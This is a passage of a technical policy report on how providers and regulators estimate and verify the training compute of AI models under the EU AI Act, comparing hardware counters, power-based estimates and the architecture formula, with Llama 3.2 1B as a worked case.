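Providers can use any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. For the invented project's estimate of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin would cover true totals from 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^24.

The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. For a model whose true total is 10^25 FLOP, a provider could report anything from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. If the estimate is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the provider therefore cannot rule out that the model has passed the systemic-risk threshold.

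The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. The AI Act requires technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest recording the number and type of chips for each training phase, their measured utilization, the duration, and the number of parameters active for each token. For a run on a public machine, the grant holder can get most of the hardware figures from the computing centre, and should ask for them before the project's account closes.

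One assumption to document is whether the estimate includes attention, most of which the architecture formula omits. The European Commission offers the formula only for "large" models, defined as those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. For an input of 8,192 tokens, that is only 683 parameters, so any language model qualifies. Yet at that length, attention can add 29% to the formula's figure, which is nearly the whole margin.

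### What performance counters measure

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have hardware counters that a centre can read during a job with little effect on its speed. The most useful one for training is tensor activity, which NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the documentation for its monitoring software, defines as the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. It is closer to hardware FLOP utilization than the busy figure in ordinary monitoring tools. Another counter measures activity on the GPU's processing units, including those waiting for data. NVIDIA considers a value below 50% on that counter a likely sign of poor use, and warns that even 80% does not prove good use.

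Tensor activity still overstates how much arithmetic the GPU does. In the documentation's example, a test program runs 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100 at about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's peak, while the counter shows about 93%. Multiplying the peak by the counter reading gives 290 TFLOP/s, which is 15% too high. The error may differ in a real training run, which does other kinds of work too.

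A reviewer also needs to know the number format, since mistaking FP8 for BF16 halves the estimate and the reverse mistake doubles it. Each reading is an average over an interval, one second by default, and does not show which program was running. If a project trains one model while another model generates data on the same GPU, the counter combines the activity of both.

Records can contain blank readings because engineers must pause the counters while they use some of Nvidia's other analysis tools. The monitoring software at the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, substitutes the ordinary busy figure when Nvidia's more detailed one is unavailable, according to the institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. A reviewer who reads old logs should therefore check which measurement a column contains.

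Very large runs produce too many logs to submit in full. In a run on 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of working GPUs, their average utilization and the total running time. A computing centre could produce the same summary for a grant holder.

### Estimating FLOP from power

GPUs generally draw more power when they do more arithmetic, so a centre can also estimate FLOP from electricity use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) fits a formula that predicts an H100 node's power draw from the FLOP it performs. The predictions were off by 11.5% on average, compared with 27–37% for estimates that used the manufacturer's maximum rated power.

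A reviewer would use the relationship in reverse, to estimate FLOP from power. This makes the error larger because part of a node's power draw does not depend on its arithmetic. If that part were half the total, an 11.5% error in power would become a 23% error in FLOP.

A researcher tested the reverse calculation in 2026 on two linked V100s, the generation before the A100. The researcher ran short language-model training jobs with 88 combinations of settings such as model size, text length and batch size, repeating each combination ten times. During the jobs, the researcher recorded the GPUs' power draw, memory activity and the traffic between them. Software counted the operations from the sizes of the matrices to get the true FLOP.

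The basic estimator took the energy used above idle, subtracted the energy for moving data and for fixed overhead, and divided the rest by the energy needed per FLOP. The researcher fitted these constants on two thirds of the workloads, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. On the held-out workloads, the median error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals had a median error of 10.4%. Deliberately misleading workloads raised the median error to about 25%.

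These results are encouraging for a centre that already records power, but two old GPUs in one workstation cannot show how well the method works on thousands of new ones, for several reasons:

- The energy per FLOP depends on the chip and the number format, and the experiment used only FP16. H100s running in FP8 would need new constants.
- Large runs lose time to networks, failures, checkpoints and slow storage. GPUs still draw power during these delays but do little or no useful arithmetic.
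- The researcher kept only workloads that kept both GPUs busy more than 80% of the time. Many projects on public machines would not qualify.
- Some centres cap power, as Alps does, so two jobs that both run at the cap could have the same power draw but do different amounts of arithmetic.

An estimator's errors may not average out over a long run. A training run repeats nearly the same step for months, so an estimator that is 20% too low on the first day will probably still be 20% too low at the end. A centre could reduce this error by running a short test on its own nodes, using the project's model and a known number of operations.

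The sensors add their own error. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's stated accuracy of 5% applies to power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two GPU generations from the early 2010s, and the company gives no figure for the A100's energy counter. AMD's MI200 and MI300 series GPUs also record their energy use, but when a centre divides a GPU into partitions, only the main partition provides the reading, according to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*.

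Some published energy figures are calculated from GPU-hours rather than measured, so they cannot be used to check those hours. For example, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for a small language model, lists 370,000 training hours on H100s and a power draw of 700 watts, the chip's rated maximum. Multiplying the two gives 259 MWh, and dividing that by 700 watts only returns the original hours.

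### Two methods, ten times apart

The hardware and architecture formulas usually give similar estimates. For 23 models whose developers published enough details, Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with an uncertainty of 0.68. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of 2, even when some inputs were guesses.

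They recommend calculating both estimates and using their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure. Both estimates fall within the Commission's 30% margin of this mean if they differ by a factor of 1.6 or less. For estimates of 10 and 14 × 10^24 FLOP, the mean is 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they differ by a factor of 2, the higher estimate falls outside the margin.

One of the eight unnamed models behind the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold is far beyond that range. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on 80 GB H100s, according to its model card. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

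Model H is very probably Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's card lists the same hours, chip and memory size for that model, and 1.23 billion parameters. This is an inference from the matching figures, since the Commission does not name the model. The card also says that Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's estimate and falls below the 10^23 threshold, which the Commission's estimate exceeds. The hours and the token count can both be correct only if the GPUs averaged about 5% of their BF16 peak on this work. The harmonic mean of the two estimates, 1.2 × 10^23, is just above the threshold and differs from each by more than 30%.

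Lower utilization explains part of the gap, since small models often use GPUs less efficiently. But the 1-billion-parameter model in *LinMix* reached 23%, and at that rate 370,000 hours would still yield 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4.6 times the token-based figure. Counting attention would raise the token-based figure, but probably not several times over. The card gives the token count as "up to" a number, so the true count could be lower, which would widen the gap.

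Another possible cause is how Meta made the model. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta cut it down from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it to match the predictions of that model and of Llama 3.1 70B. Running the 70B model takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 19 times what the small model needs to train on the same token. If the 370,000 hours included this work, the architecture formula would leave out most of the arithmetic.

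However, Meta lists the 86,000 GPU-hours for generating the predictions in a separate column. Its total of 916,000 hours equals those hours plus the training hours of the 1B and 3B models, so the 370,000 hours probably exclude the time spent generating predictions. The remaining explanations are that the GPUs spent much of their time waiting, perhaps for stored predictions to load, or that the hours also cover fine-tuning, repeated runs or abandoned runs. Scheduler accounts and counters would distinguish between these, but Meta's card does not include them.

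The discrepancy does little to weaken the case for the Commission's threshold. Using the lower figure for Model H reduces the median of the eight examples from about 1.55 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The discrepancy matters more for a project with a grant of a few hundred thousand GPU-hours, which could fall above or below the threshold depending on the method.

### Checking declared and undeclared runs

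Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a more than tenfold gap between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Llama 3.2 1B comes very close to that limit, even though Meta itself published both the hours and the token count. A gap of this size is therefore a good reason to ask for logs, but weak evidence of deception.

The comparison also cannot detect a provider that invents consistent figures, because the provider supplies all of them. A regulator could make a separate estimate from energy records, but these usually come from the provider too. Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

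Cloud companies could supply some independent evidence from the data they already keep for billing. If one customer rents thousands of GPUs on a fast network for months, that suggests a large training run. The customer's total hours give only an upper limit on the run's size, though, and it is unclear whether EU law lets regulators demand the data. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes enforcement harder. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that AI developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for the data to prove that they comply.

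Public supercomputers are easier to check. The centre has the application, knows the users, keeps records of their jobs and usually has no stake in the model's legal status. A holder could ask the centre for a signed statement of the hours, chips and average counter readings for the jobs that trained the model. This would support the hardware estimate, but the centre could not vouch for synthetic data or inherited weights that came from elsewhere.

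Finding undeclared runs starts with identifying who has enough hardware. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and mapping large clusters using public reports, chip sales and satellite images. The revoked 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. In BF16, that is the peak of about 100,000 H100s and nearly twice that of Aurora, so the threshold would miss many machines that can exceed 10^25 FLOP in weeks.

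Regulators could also infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. This needs no data from the developer, but it would probably overestimate the compute of distilled models such as Llama 3.2 1B. Employees could also report violations, and EU whistleblower rules already protect those who do. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors could in principle reveal both false and missing declarations, but the technology for a complete system did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025. They expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new laws or international agreements.
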